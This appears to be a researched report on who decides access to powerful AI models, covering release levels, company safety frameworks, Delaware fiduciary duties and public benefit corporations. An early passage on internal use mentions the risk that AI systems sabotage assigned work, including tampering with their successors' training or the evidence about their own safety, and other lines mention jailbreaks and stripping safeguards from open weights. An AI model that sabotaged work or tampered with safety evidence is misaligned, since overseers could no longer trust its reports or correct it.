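# Shareholder duties, competition and decisions about who may use powerful AI models

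## Who decides who may use a powerful AI model?

Companies that build the most capable AI models also choose who may use them. A developer can keep a model for its own staff, share it with a few partners, sell it, offer it to everyone or publish the model itself. An access decision is the choice of who may use a model, in what form, from when and on what terms. Executives usually make these decisions. They answer to directors, who answer to shareholders, and the company needs money and has competitors.

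On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the top danger level in the company's own rules for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI could sell Astra and accept that some buyers would use it to break into systems. It could release the model first to people who defend software, giving them time to repair flaws before attackers found them, but earn much less. Or it could keep Astra to itself, which would deny the tool to both attackers and defenders and would not stop another company from building its equal.

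OpenAI prepared a release with stronger safeguards, which cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

### From internal use to open weights

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) splits the release of a model into the form of access and the group that gets it. A government safety institute might receive a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) while the public gets a chat window. In practice, access falls on a rough scale from narrow to wide. A company that widens access gains users and usually income, but gives up control.

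The narrowest form of access is internal use. The company doesn't sell access to the model, but its staff can use it for code and research, including research on the next model. The company can log every session and switch the model off at will, but internal use still carries risks. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), cover the risk that AI systems sabotage the work people give them. Anthropic expects this risk to apply in the near term mostly to models that AI companies use heavily themselves, because such models could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

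In a restricted release, the company gives the model only to selected users, such as vetted security organisations. It may charge them, but a short list of partners brings in little revenue compared with a public launch. The company knows who every user is, can write monitoring into the contract and can end the arrangement. In October 2024 Anthropic described how it would choose such partners in a non-binding plan, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Staff would judge a partner's overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use. The vetting makes up for technical safeguards that are weaker for these partners, because a safety tester may need answers that the model refuses to give anyone else.

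Paid access usually runs through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends requests to a model on the company's servers, and the company charges by use. The company keeps the weights and can monitor how customers use the model. Under Anthropic's 2024 plan, automatic classifiers screen requests and answers as they pass, slower and more thorough checks follow, and staff look for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round safeguards. The company can close an account within minutes, but the customer keeps any working exploit they have already saved.

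General release opens the model to anyone who signs up, often through a free or cheap chat application. This is the largest market. The same monitoring still works, but nobody has vetted the users, and one attacker is harder to spot among many millions of people. The company can still withdraw the model in principle, but by then people and businesses have built their work around it, and as Kembery and Reed point out, taking access away can harm them. Limiting access is therefore easier before a launch than afterwards, which is a large part of why the first decision matters.

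Open weights are the only level of access that a company has no way to reverse. The company publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. It collects no fee per use, though it may profit indirectly, for instance by selling hosting or by drawing developers to its technology. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains that users can remove the safeguards and train the model further to add dangerous skills, with nobody watching. If someone finds a flaw, the company can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it, and malicious users have good reason not to.

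Restricting access to a model can cause harm as well as prevent it, so wider access is not always the less responsible choice. Seger and colleagues argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, but they also said that openness lets outsiders examine a model, speeds up useful work and keeps a few companies from controlling everything. Kembery and Reed make a similar case about too little access, which they say slows safety research, leaves valuable uses undeveloped and concentrates power over the technology. Whether a company protects the public by keeping a flaw-finding model from the people who maintain hospital software depends on who else has such a model and how fast the maintainers can make repairs.

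Not every delay is an access decision, either. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay that the press described in two ways. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) presented it as a pause in release and noted that the company's shares jumped. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) called it a training delay, which is the better description. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Customers kept every model they already had. A company that trains later will probably release later too, but it has not yet decided who may use the new model.

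### Limits by country, customer and purpose

At every level of access short of open weights, the company can set further limits on who uses a model and for what purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries where they offer their services, and neither list includes China. In September 2025 Anthropic also began turning away companies whose majority owners are in countries not on its list, wherever those companies operate. Limits on purpose apply even to customers in good standing. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announced measures to stop people from using Claude to find new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography.

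How well these limits work depends on what the company knows about its users. It can check a billing address fairly easily, but a user's purpose is harder to check because a request to find a flaw in a program reads much the same whether the user wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. If the company releases the model's weights openly, the licence can still forbid a use, but the company cannot see who ignores it.

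### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders own the company's stock, elect its directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger, but they do not run the business. The directors form the board, which has final authority inside the company and appoints the chief executive. The board delegates the daily work to executives, including most decisions about who may use the company's AI models.

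Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of care and loyalty. Care means roughly that they inform themselves before they decide, and loyalty means that they do not put their own interests first. Shareholders who believe directors have broken this duty can sue on the corporation's behalf, but they cannot order a product launch themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations. Directors of these for-profit corporations must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit.

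Investors' voting power need not match their financial stake, either. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a trust with no financial stake in the company can appoint four of the seven directors. Someone who bought shares on the first day has a claim on the profits but very little say over who may use the next model.

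### Safety frameworks and the formal decision

Corporate law determines who holds authority but provides little guidance on how to judge a model like Astra, so the companies wrote their own rules, called safety frameworks. These published rules cover testing models for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required before use or release. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two capability thresholds in OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability, Astra's level in cybersecurity, could open new routes to such harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well.

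The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI now publishes a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules. The company uses its Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including the parts that go beyond what the law requires.

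In 2024 Kembery and Reed found that these frameworks described dangerous capabilities at length but had almost no procedure for deciding which people should get which kind of access. OpenAI's, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties without giving criteria for who counts as trusted. Kembery and Reed found Anthropic's newly announced plan for tiered access encouraging, but they called decisions across the industry ad hoc, opaque and short of evidence. They proposed a grid with forms of access along one side and groups of users along the other. For each cell, the company would test what that group could do with that form of access and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking it. The grid they printed was hypothetical, and they had no evidence that using one would improve a company's decisions, though their criticism of the missing procedures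 does not depend on such evidence.

The current frameworks fill part of this gap. Anthropic's version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, provides for trusted users who are exempt from some automatic filters. It also requires a designated official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to review major contracts such as deployment partnerships. The two tests for choosing partners remain in the non-binding plan of 2024. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards for each case, and in November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The February 2025 version of the framework from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, required an internal governance body to accept a safety case, a reasoned argument that the model's risks are acceptable,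 before general availability. All three companies therefore have a checkpoint before public release, but a published rule that matches groups of users to forms of access, which Kembery and Reed wanted, is still mostly missing.

The documents are clearer about who signs.

| Company | Who formally decides | On what basis | Who stands above the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designated alternate | Recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group | The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release |
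| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk assessment by internal experts, with staff feedback | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which receive the decision and in some cases must approve the risk report |
| Google DeepMind | A governance body inside the company (framework of February 2025) | A safety case | The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company |

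The OpenAI row combines two sources. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns the decision to the company's "Leadership", while Stokel-Walker names the chief executive. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so it can release a new model to the public between two reports. If the new model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must provide a separate analysis.

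Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires executives to defer to the board on a question like a dangerous release. This is broadly consistent with the table, since executives decide under a company policy that the board can change. At OpenAI and Anthropic, then, the chief executive ordinarily decides whether to release a model, and people with the power to object have to step in.

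### Law, money and rivals

A chief executive in that position who wants to hold a model back may face several pressures to release it, and these call for different remedies.

Directors' legal duty to shareholders is one factor that may affect who can use a powerful AI model. If directors were required to choose the most profitable launch, a court could enforce that duty, and removing it would mean changing corporate law or the company's charter. Whether they have such a duty is a legal question that doesn't depend on the company's need for cash.

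Investors and employees can put pressure on a company without going to court. Investors can decline to fund the next round, and employees can leave for a competitor. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman was back four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than fears about AI safety, so the episode did not test a decision about releasing a model. It does show that a board's legal power may have little effect when people the company depends on oppose its use, and a better statute on directors' duties would not have helped that board.

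Competition also influences these decisions. Anthropic promised to stop development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is the logic of race dynamics, in which each company moves faster than it thinks wise because it expects the others to do so. Anthropic has an obvious interest in an argument that excuses it from a burdensome promise, and it concedes in the same passage that the situation "has not yet arisen".

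In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but thinks a company can also lead its rivals to improve, because recruits and customers reward visible care. He writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, though he is not a neutral source. If he is right, competition leaves a company more room for restraint than the February argument implies. Where he is wrong, even a company with patient shareholders and ample cash will need an agreement or rule that also binds its rivals, because the pressure comes from outside the company.

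## Must directors release a model if release would be profitable?

Directors usually don't have to release a model just because release would be profitable. Directors of an ordinary for-profit corporation have to pursue value for its shareholders, but they choose the means and the timing, and courts rarely overrule a choice that directors made honestly and with some care. A board may delay release for three months of extra safety work if it believes the model will be worth more to the company afterward.

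Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware, where large US companies usually incorporate. The law of the state of incorporation governs directors' duties, wherever the company has its offices. OpenAI and Anthropic are also incorporated in Delaware, but as public benefit corporations, whose directors have a statutory duty to balance profit against other interests. Directors of an ordinary corporation have no such duty, so they would find it harder to justify holding a model back.

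### What directors owe

In its simple form, the rule is that a traditional for-profit corporation has the single aim of maximising its stockholders' profits (Latsonas, 2026, *The Punctilio of Humanity*). Delaware judges would mostly agree, but they give directors a long time to achieve that aim. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Travis Laster, a judge on the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes, reviewed two centuries of cases and concluded that directors must try to maximise the company's value over the long term. He added that directors may consider employees, customers or the public when doing so helps the company, and that a company whose harmful conduct makes it a pariah won't create lasting value for its shareholders.

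Courts find a breach of the duty of care only if directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves. The duty of loyalty covers self-dealing, but it also requires good faith, which means that directors must actually be trying to benefit the company and its shareholders.

People arguing about whether directors "must" maximise profit often confuse two standards that Laster separates. The standard of conduct is what directors ought to do. The standard of review is the test a court applies when somebody sues them, and it is much more forgiving. Under the business judgment rule, the court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was good for the company. If a shareholder can't rebut that presumption, the court doesn't consider whether a better decision was available, and the shareholder wins only if no rational person could have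 thought the decision served the company.

### A three-month delay goes to court

Suppose an ordinary Delaware corporation has finished a model that it expects to bring in $2 billion a quarter. Its testers report that the model helps inexperienced attackers break into hospital networks. The directors read the test results and the sales forecast, question the engineers at two meetings and vote to wait three months for better safeguards. No director has a stake in a rival. A shareholder sues because she thinks the delay is a $2 billion mistake.

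The shareholder's first problem is that the claim belongs to the company, which lost the sales, and the board controls the company's lawsuits. She therefore has to bring a derivative suit, in which any damages go to the company. She must also either ask the board to sue its own members or show the court that asking would be futile.

The Delaware Supreme Court set the current test for futility in 2021 in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*, summarised by Justia. Facebook had spent more than $20 million defending a share plan that would have let Mark Zuckerberg give away most of his wealth and keep control, and a pension fund wanted to recover the money from those responsible. The fund lost because it had not first asked the board to sue. A court now asks three things about each director: whether they gained personally from the alleged misconduct, whether they face a substantial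 likelihood of liability, and whether they depend on someone who gained from it or faces such liability. The suit can continue only if at least one answer is yes for at least half the board. In our example, that means five of the nine directors, and the shareholder has none.

Shareholders often look for such facts by demanding to see the company's books and records. Delaware narrowed their right to do so in March 2025 with a statute known as SB 21. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026) describes the law as a response to fears that companies would leave the state. Shareholders can now inspect little beyond formal documents such as minutes and board papers. If a director gave a different reason for the delay in a private email, a shareholder would usually not see that email before suing.

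If she gets past this stage, she still faces the business judgment rule, which the directors can easily satisfy. A serious incident might cost the company $40 billion in lost customers, lawsuits and new restrictions. If waiting lowers the chance of such an incident by five percentage points, it saves an expected $2 billion, which is enough to cover the cost of the delay. The directors don't have to prove these numbers. They only need a rational belief that waiting makes sense for reasons like these. The risk is plausible, since plaintiffs have repeatedly sued OpenAI for releasing models too quickly and without adequate safety testing, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). Several suits claim that ChatGPT encouraged users to kill themselves.

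The $2 billion figure also overstates the harm, because it is revenue rather than profit and many customers will still buy three months later. A rival might win some of them permanently, but boards routinely weigh losses of that kind.

Even careless directors would probably pay no damages. Delaware lets companies include a clause in their charters (founding documents) that frees directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, and most large companies have one. The clause doesn't cover disloyalty or bad faith, and a shareholder could still ask for an injunction, a court order to act or stop acting. But a judge is very unlikely to order a company to launch a product over its board's safety concerns, and the three months would probably be over before the trial.

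At the leading AI companies the chief executive usually makes the release decision, so the suit might name the chief executive too. Officers, like directors, owe duties of care and loyalty, and Laster notes that courts can review their decisions by the same tests. But Delaware charters cannot free officers from damages in a derivative suit, so a grossly careless chief executive is more exposed to damages than a grossly careless director. Officers must also obey the board, so a chief executive who released the model after the board had voted to wait would be in more legal trouble than one who waited.

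### Facts that would help the shareholder

A shareholder challenging a delayed release would be helped most by a conflict of interest among the directors. If five of the nine directors held large stakes in a rival that gained from the delay, they would lose the protection of the business judgment rule and would have to prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company, in both process and substance. Owning shares in the company itself is not a conflict. Laster explains that Delaware courts treat such holdings as a reason to trust directors, because those directors lose money when other shareholders do.

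The 2025 statute made self-interested limits on access easier to defend but hardly changed the position of a board with no conflict. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) explains that the statute created a safe harbour for conflicted transactions, which blocks both damages and court orders if the company follows the prescribed steps. A controlling shareholder might, for example, have an AI company keep its best model off the market and license it only to another firm that he owns. Courts used to defer to such a deal only if both an independent committee and a majority of the minority shareholders had approved it. Either approval is now enough, except when the controller is taking the company private, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*. The Delaware Supreme Court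 upheld the change on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway*.

The directors' defence would also be weaker if they had not deliberated. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable after they approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, based on a short oral presentation. If our board had voted to shelve the model without reading the test results, the shareholder could argue that it was grossly negligent. The charter clause would still block damages unless she could show that the directors had knowingly neglected their job, which counts as bad faith.

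Whether directors may delay release also depends heavily on their motive. Suppose the minutes record that release would be best for shareholders over any period, that delay would bring the company no benefit, and that the board chose delay for the good of humanity. Those directors have admitted that they were not trying to serve shareholders. That is a breach of loyalty, so neither the business judgment rule nor the charter clause would protect them. A board that chose the same delay would be safe if it said, and believed, that a rushed launch might ruin the company's reputation. Motive is hard to prove, however, when directors take advice on what to write down.

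### Cases that shareholders won

The best-known authority for shareholders is *Dodge v. Ford*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford's company had a huge cash surplus, but he stopped paying special dividends. He wanted to cut the price of cars and build a larger factory, and he spoke of spreading the benefits to workers and buyers. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. The court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. Ford had hurt his case by talking as if the shareholders had already made enough money. But the court refused to stop the new factory, because judges are not business experts. A decision about when to launch a model looks more like Ford's decision to build the factory than his decision to withhold dividends.

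Delaware's closest equivalent is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). eBay owned more than a quarter of craigslist, a classified advertising site that charged for very few listings. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, who controlled craigslist, adopted a takeover defence that limited what eBay could do with its shares. They said they were protecting the site's culture of community service. The Court of Chancery struck the defence down. In the judge's view, people who choose the for-profit form cannot use corporate power to defend a mission that openly excludes value for shareholders.

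However, the court let craigslist keep its unprofitable practices, such as free advertisements, and objected instead to a legal device aimed at another shareholder. An AI company that gave security researchers free access, or kept a model from the public, would be in the same position as craigslist with its free advertisements. It would conflict with the *eBay* ruling if its founders rewrote the rights of an investor who wanted a faster launch and justified the change by the company's mission alone.

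*Revlon* (1986) is the strictest of these cases, but it applies only in special circumstances. According to Laster, Pantry Pride had raised its bid for the cosmetics maker Revlon from $47.50 a share to $56.25. Revlon's directors instead signed a deal at $57.25 with the investment firm Forstmann Little and gave it protections that shut out further bids, partly because Forstmann had promised to support the price of notes that Revlon had issued to investors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. A board may look after other groups when shareholders benefit too, but once it has decided to sell the company for cash, shareholders can no longer benefit from the company's long-term future, so the directors must get them the best price.

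This rule can force a board to sell a withheld model to a buyer who will release it. Suppose the board of an ordinary AI company has decided to sell the company. One bidder offers $100 billion in cash and plans to release the model to everyone. Another offers $95 billion and promises to limit access to vetted security organisations. If both offers are equally certain to go through, the board must take the $100 billion. It could have withheld the model for years if the company had stayed independent, but it cannot accept $5 billion less to ensure that the buyer withholds it.

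In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis discusses the familiar example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square, he says, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

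That is right on the facts Gadinis assumes, but a board does not generally have to sell just because somebody offers a premium. Laster describes the *Airgas* case, in which the Court of Chancery let a board reject a bid above the market price because the directors believed, after a proper investigation, that the company was worth more in the long run. Twitter's directors would have struggled to justify a refusal because their own advisers had told them the price was high, which left distrust of Musk as the only reason to refuse.

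Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* reports that two former shareholders of Groq, which makes AI chips, have sued its directors in Delaware. They allege that the directors transferred the company's technology and engineers to Nvidia for roughly $20 billion without a shareholder vote or a process aimed at getting the best price. The complaint concerns price and procedure, not who may use a model.

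### Losses elsewhere in a shareholder's portfolio

Most shareholders in large companies also own shares in many others. If a model earns its developer $2 billion but helps criminals do $10 billion of damage to banks, hospitals and retailers, an investor who owns shares in all of them may end up poorer. Do the developer's directors owe that investor anything for the $10 billion?

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, asked the Court of Chancery to hold that directors must avoid profits that damage the economy. He argued that directors owe duties to "stockholders", and that sensible investors diversify, so their returns follow the whole economy. His complaint accused Meta of putting user engagement ahead of teenagers' mental health and of failing to police criminals and misinformation. It contrasted the $5 billion that Meta said it had spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent buying back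 its own shares in 2021. On this theory, Zuckerberg had a conflict of interest because most of his wealth was in Meta, so he gained from its profits and felt little of the wider harm.

Laster dismissed the case. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as holders of that one company's stock, not as investors in other companies, as employees or as members of the public. He supported this with *Revlon*, in which the board had tried to protect the company's noteholders. The Supreme Court did not let directors count the noteholders' interest in their notes, even though many of them probably still owned Revlon shares.

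He also doubted that the alternative would work as McRitchie hoped, drawing on an argument by the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock. An investor who owns shares in several competitors gains if they all produce less and charge more, even though customers lose. In AI, a duty to serve such investors might lead directors to slow a dangerous race, but it might also lead them to keep useful models scarce and expensive.

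Under *McRitchie*, then, the $10 billion counts only to the extent that the developer bears it through lawsuits, lost customers or regulation. Directors may take that part into account, and a careful board would. Laster agreed that harm to outsiders is a serious problem but thought corporate law was the wrong way to address it, partly because companies that disliked stricter Delaware law could incorporate in another state. A company's charter could also limit its business to activities that don't profit at the expense of the wider economy, and directors would then have to stay within that limit.

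### Duties that favour caution

Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly break the law to make money for the company, however small the fine. Laster quotes an earlier case as saying that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." If a statute forbids the release of a model without certain safeguards, a forecast of $2 billion a quarter does not excuse directors who release it without them.

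Directors also have a duty of oversight, named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Chancery decision. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal and safety problems to the board, and they must not ignore the warnings it produces. A breach counts as disloyalty, so the usual charter clause does not protect them from damages.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit go ahead alleging that the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had failed to oversee food safety. The company had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss the subject and did not require managers to report problems, although inspectors had been finding them for years. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made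 only ice cream, so its directors could not leave the subject entirely to managers.

Similarly, if an AI company's main product can help people attack computer networks, its board should have a regular way of hearing about dangerous test results. The law firm Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) also says directors must set up and monitor systems for governing AI, particularly where AI is a mission-critical risk.

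Actual liability is much less certain. A shareholder has to show bad faith, and a board that listened to its safety team and then made a poor decision has not acted in bad faith. Courts have also been more willing to apply *Caremark* when a company broke the law than when it took a business risk that went wrong. A shareholder would therefore have a weak case over a lawful release that turned out badly, but a stronger one if the release broke a statutory safety rule. As states begin to require AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, more of the reckless releases will break such a rule.

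Judges have kept extending the oversight duty to new subjects. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures* (2026) describes a ruling that directors and senior officers may be liable if they fail to respond in good faith to clear warnings of sexual misconduct at work. In June 2026 shareholders brought an oversight case against the board of Uber, which then faced 3,571 lawsuits in one federal court over alleged sexual misconduct by drivers. They allege that the board heard repeatedly that fewer than 40% of users believed the company took safety seriously, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Board Sued Over Alleged 'Serial' Compliance Failures, Sexual Abuse Lawsuits* (2026). An AI company facing hundreds of injury claims over its chatbot could expect a similar complaint.

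No Delaware court has yet issued a final decision applying *Caremark* to a failure of AI governance, lawyers at the firm Akerman wrote in June 2026 in Law360's *Operational AI Washing*. The derivative suits that shareholders have filed against AI developers are mostly about training data:

- **Adobe, April 2026.** The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) describes claims of breach of fiduciary duty, waste and securities violations against 14 current and former directors and officers.
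- **Microsoft, June 2026.** Shareholders allege that directors knowingly allowed copyright infringement, according to The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit, Silent AI, and D&O Exposure* (2026). Microsoft is a Washington State corporation, so this claim won't settle any question of Delaware law.
- **Alphabet, November 2026.** The complaint accuses the board of ignoring warnings about unlawful training on creative works, images and voiceprints, as reported in Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

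In all three complaints, the plaintiffs accuse directors of tolerating too much legal risk in pursuing AI. None of them objects to a board keeping a finished model off the market. This fits the law, because the business judgment rule usually protects directors against claims that they were too cautious, while a claim that they ignored warnings can overcome it. Directors can still face pressure from investors, who can sell their shares or replace the board without proving any breach.

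### What a company tells investors about safety

Securities law, which is mostly federal, adds a separate risk. Investors can sue if a company knowingly or recklessly makes a false or misleading statement about something important and they lose money when the truth comes out. The business judgment rule doesn't protect against these suits, because they challenge what the company said rather than whether its decision was wise.

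Suppose a company tells investors that outside experts test every model before release, but it skipped those tests for its last two launches. If its shares fall when a newspaper reports this, the investors have a plausible claim. Their claim would be much weaker if the company had said only that it "takes safety seriously", because courts usually treat such phrases as too vague to rely on.

Claims about AI now regularly lead to these suits. *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era* (Sneider, 2026) counts 15 AI-related securities class actions in 2024, more than twice the number in 2023, and another 12 in the first half of 2025. In January 2025, the federal securities regulator also acted against Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company that had exaggerated how well its AI took orders without human help. Most such cases involve overstated performance, but a false statement about safety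 testing would fall under the same rules.

This liability pushes companies towards accuracy more than towards caution. A company can meet its obligations by testing its models as promised, or by promising less. It can also warn investors in its prospectus that it may hold products back, which makes a later delay harder to challenge. Staying silent about a delay is risky if the company has told the market that the launch is on schedule. In August 2026 a Microsoft shareholder sued over more ordinary commercial statements, alleging that executives praised the company's AI products while it infringed copyright and fell behind other developers (Law360, *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*). The suit does not claim that the executives had a duty to beat those developers.

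### The dispute over shareholder value

Scholars have argued about the purpose of corporations since at least 1931, when Adolf Berle wrote that managers hold all their powers for the benefit of shareholders. E. Merrick Dodd replied that public opinion was coming to expect business to serve society as well. Berle conceded in 1954 that Dodd had won, but Laster points out that Berle was referring to managers' attitudes, not the law.

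Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, has put the case for shareholders most firmly. In 2015, while still in office, he wrote that directors must make "stockholder welfare their sole end", within the limits of their discretion, and may help others only as a means to that end. He thought it dangerous to pretend otherwise, because people who believe corporations will look after the public may not push for the regulation that would protect it. Since leaving the bench, he has become more sympathetic to changing corporate law, but he still describes directors' current duty the same way.

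Others think directors' discretion matters more. The law professor Lynn Stout argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that directors have no enforceable duty to maximise profit, since courts let them give to charity, pay generous wages and turn down profitable business. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, cites scholars who consider the public benefit corporation nearly redundant because the business judgment rule already protects most directors of ordinary companies who take into account interests other than shareholders'.

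Much of the disagreement between Strine and Stout arises because Strine describes what directors should aim for and Stout describes what a court will punish. Both views would allow a three-month delay. Strine would allow it because a board can nearly always find an honest link between safer products and long-term value, and Stout would add that nobody could stop the board anyway.

Strine's and Stout's views differ on whether directors may permanently withhold a model because it would hurt strangers, when they expect it to be profitable and see no risk to the company itself. On Strine's view, refusing to release it breaches their duty, even if they write careful minutes and no court finds out. Conscientious directors would have to release the model, change the charter or resign. On Stout's view, they may refuse, and shareholders who object can elect a different board. Strine's account fits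 the Delaware cases better, above all *Revlon* and *eBay*. Stout's is a better guide to what happens to directors in practice, so long as they do not announce that shareholders will get nothing in return.

Directors' beliefs about the law may matter more than which scholar is right. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose work the *Harvard Law Review* chapter builds on, argue that boards drop social commitments partly because they think they have a duty to maximise shareholder value. A board that believes this might release a model it considers unsafe even though no court would require it to. Better legal advice would be enough to correct that mistake and would cost far less than a new corporate form.

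## What changes when the company is a public benefit corporation?

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may keep a profitable model off the market purely because it would hurt people outside the company, and they may record that reason in the minutes. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who recorded the same reason would be admitting a breach of the duty of loyalty. But PBC directors may also release the model to make money, and very few people can sue them for it.

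### Three interests to balance

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) by amending its corporate law in August 2013, according to *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020). The rules are in eight short sections, 361 to 368, of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*. The rest of Delaware corporate law still applies, so PBC directors keep the duty of oversight and may not knowingly break the law for profit.

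Section 365 requires directors to balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of affected people and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation, but it does not rank or weight them. For a model that finds security flaws, the interests of affected people alone support both sharing and restricting access, because those people include patients in hospitals that could use the model to repair their systems and patients in hospitals that attackers might break into.

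The test for a balancing decision is about as lenient as the business judgment rule. Directors satisfy their duties if they informed themselves, had no personal stake, and did not make a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A shareholder therefore cannot win just by showing that the board struck a poor balance.

Section 365 also reduces directors' risk of having to pay damages. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest do not act disloyally or in bad faith merely by failing to meet the balancing requirement. The usual charter clause limiting directors' liability therefore protects them from damages for that failure.

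### Two boards make opposite decisions

Suppose two PBCs each have the model from the earlier example, which would bring in $2 billion a quarter and helps inexperienced attackers break into hospital networks.

The first board reads the test results, hears its safety team's objections and votes to release. The minutes record that the revenue will pay for safety research, that hospitals can use the model for defence, and that a rival is about to launch something similar. Six weeks later, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital. A shareholder sues, saying the board neglected the public. She will probably lose, because the directors informed themselves, had nothing personal to gain and made a choice that some sensible people would have made. The hospital's patients can't sue under the balancing duty, because under Section 365 directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's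 interest in the public benefit. The patients would need some other ground, such as ordinary injury law.

The second board sees the same evidence and decides never to release the model, stating that it expects no benefit to the company. A shareholder sues over the lost $2 billion a quarter, and she will probably lose too. Her best argument is that a board that gave shareholders nothing did not balance their interests against anyone else's. If the company still sells its other models, it can easily reply that shareholders benefit from those sales.

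Either board could still lose the statute's protection through a conflict of interest or a failure to deliberate, as an ordinary board could.

### Who may sue

The public can't sue to enforce the balancing duty, so enforcement falls to shareholders. Under section 367, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Ordinary derivative suits have no minimum holding, as Open Casebook points out, so a single share can be enough.

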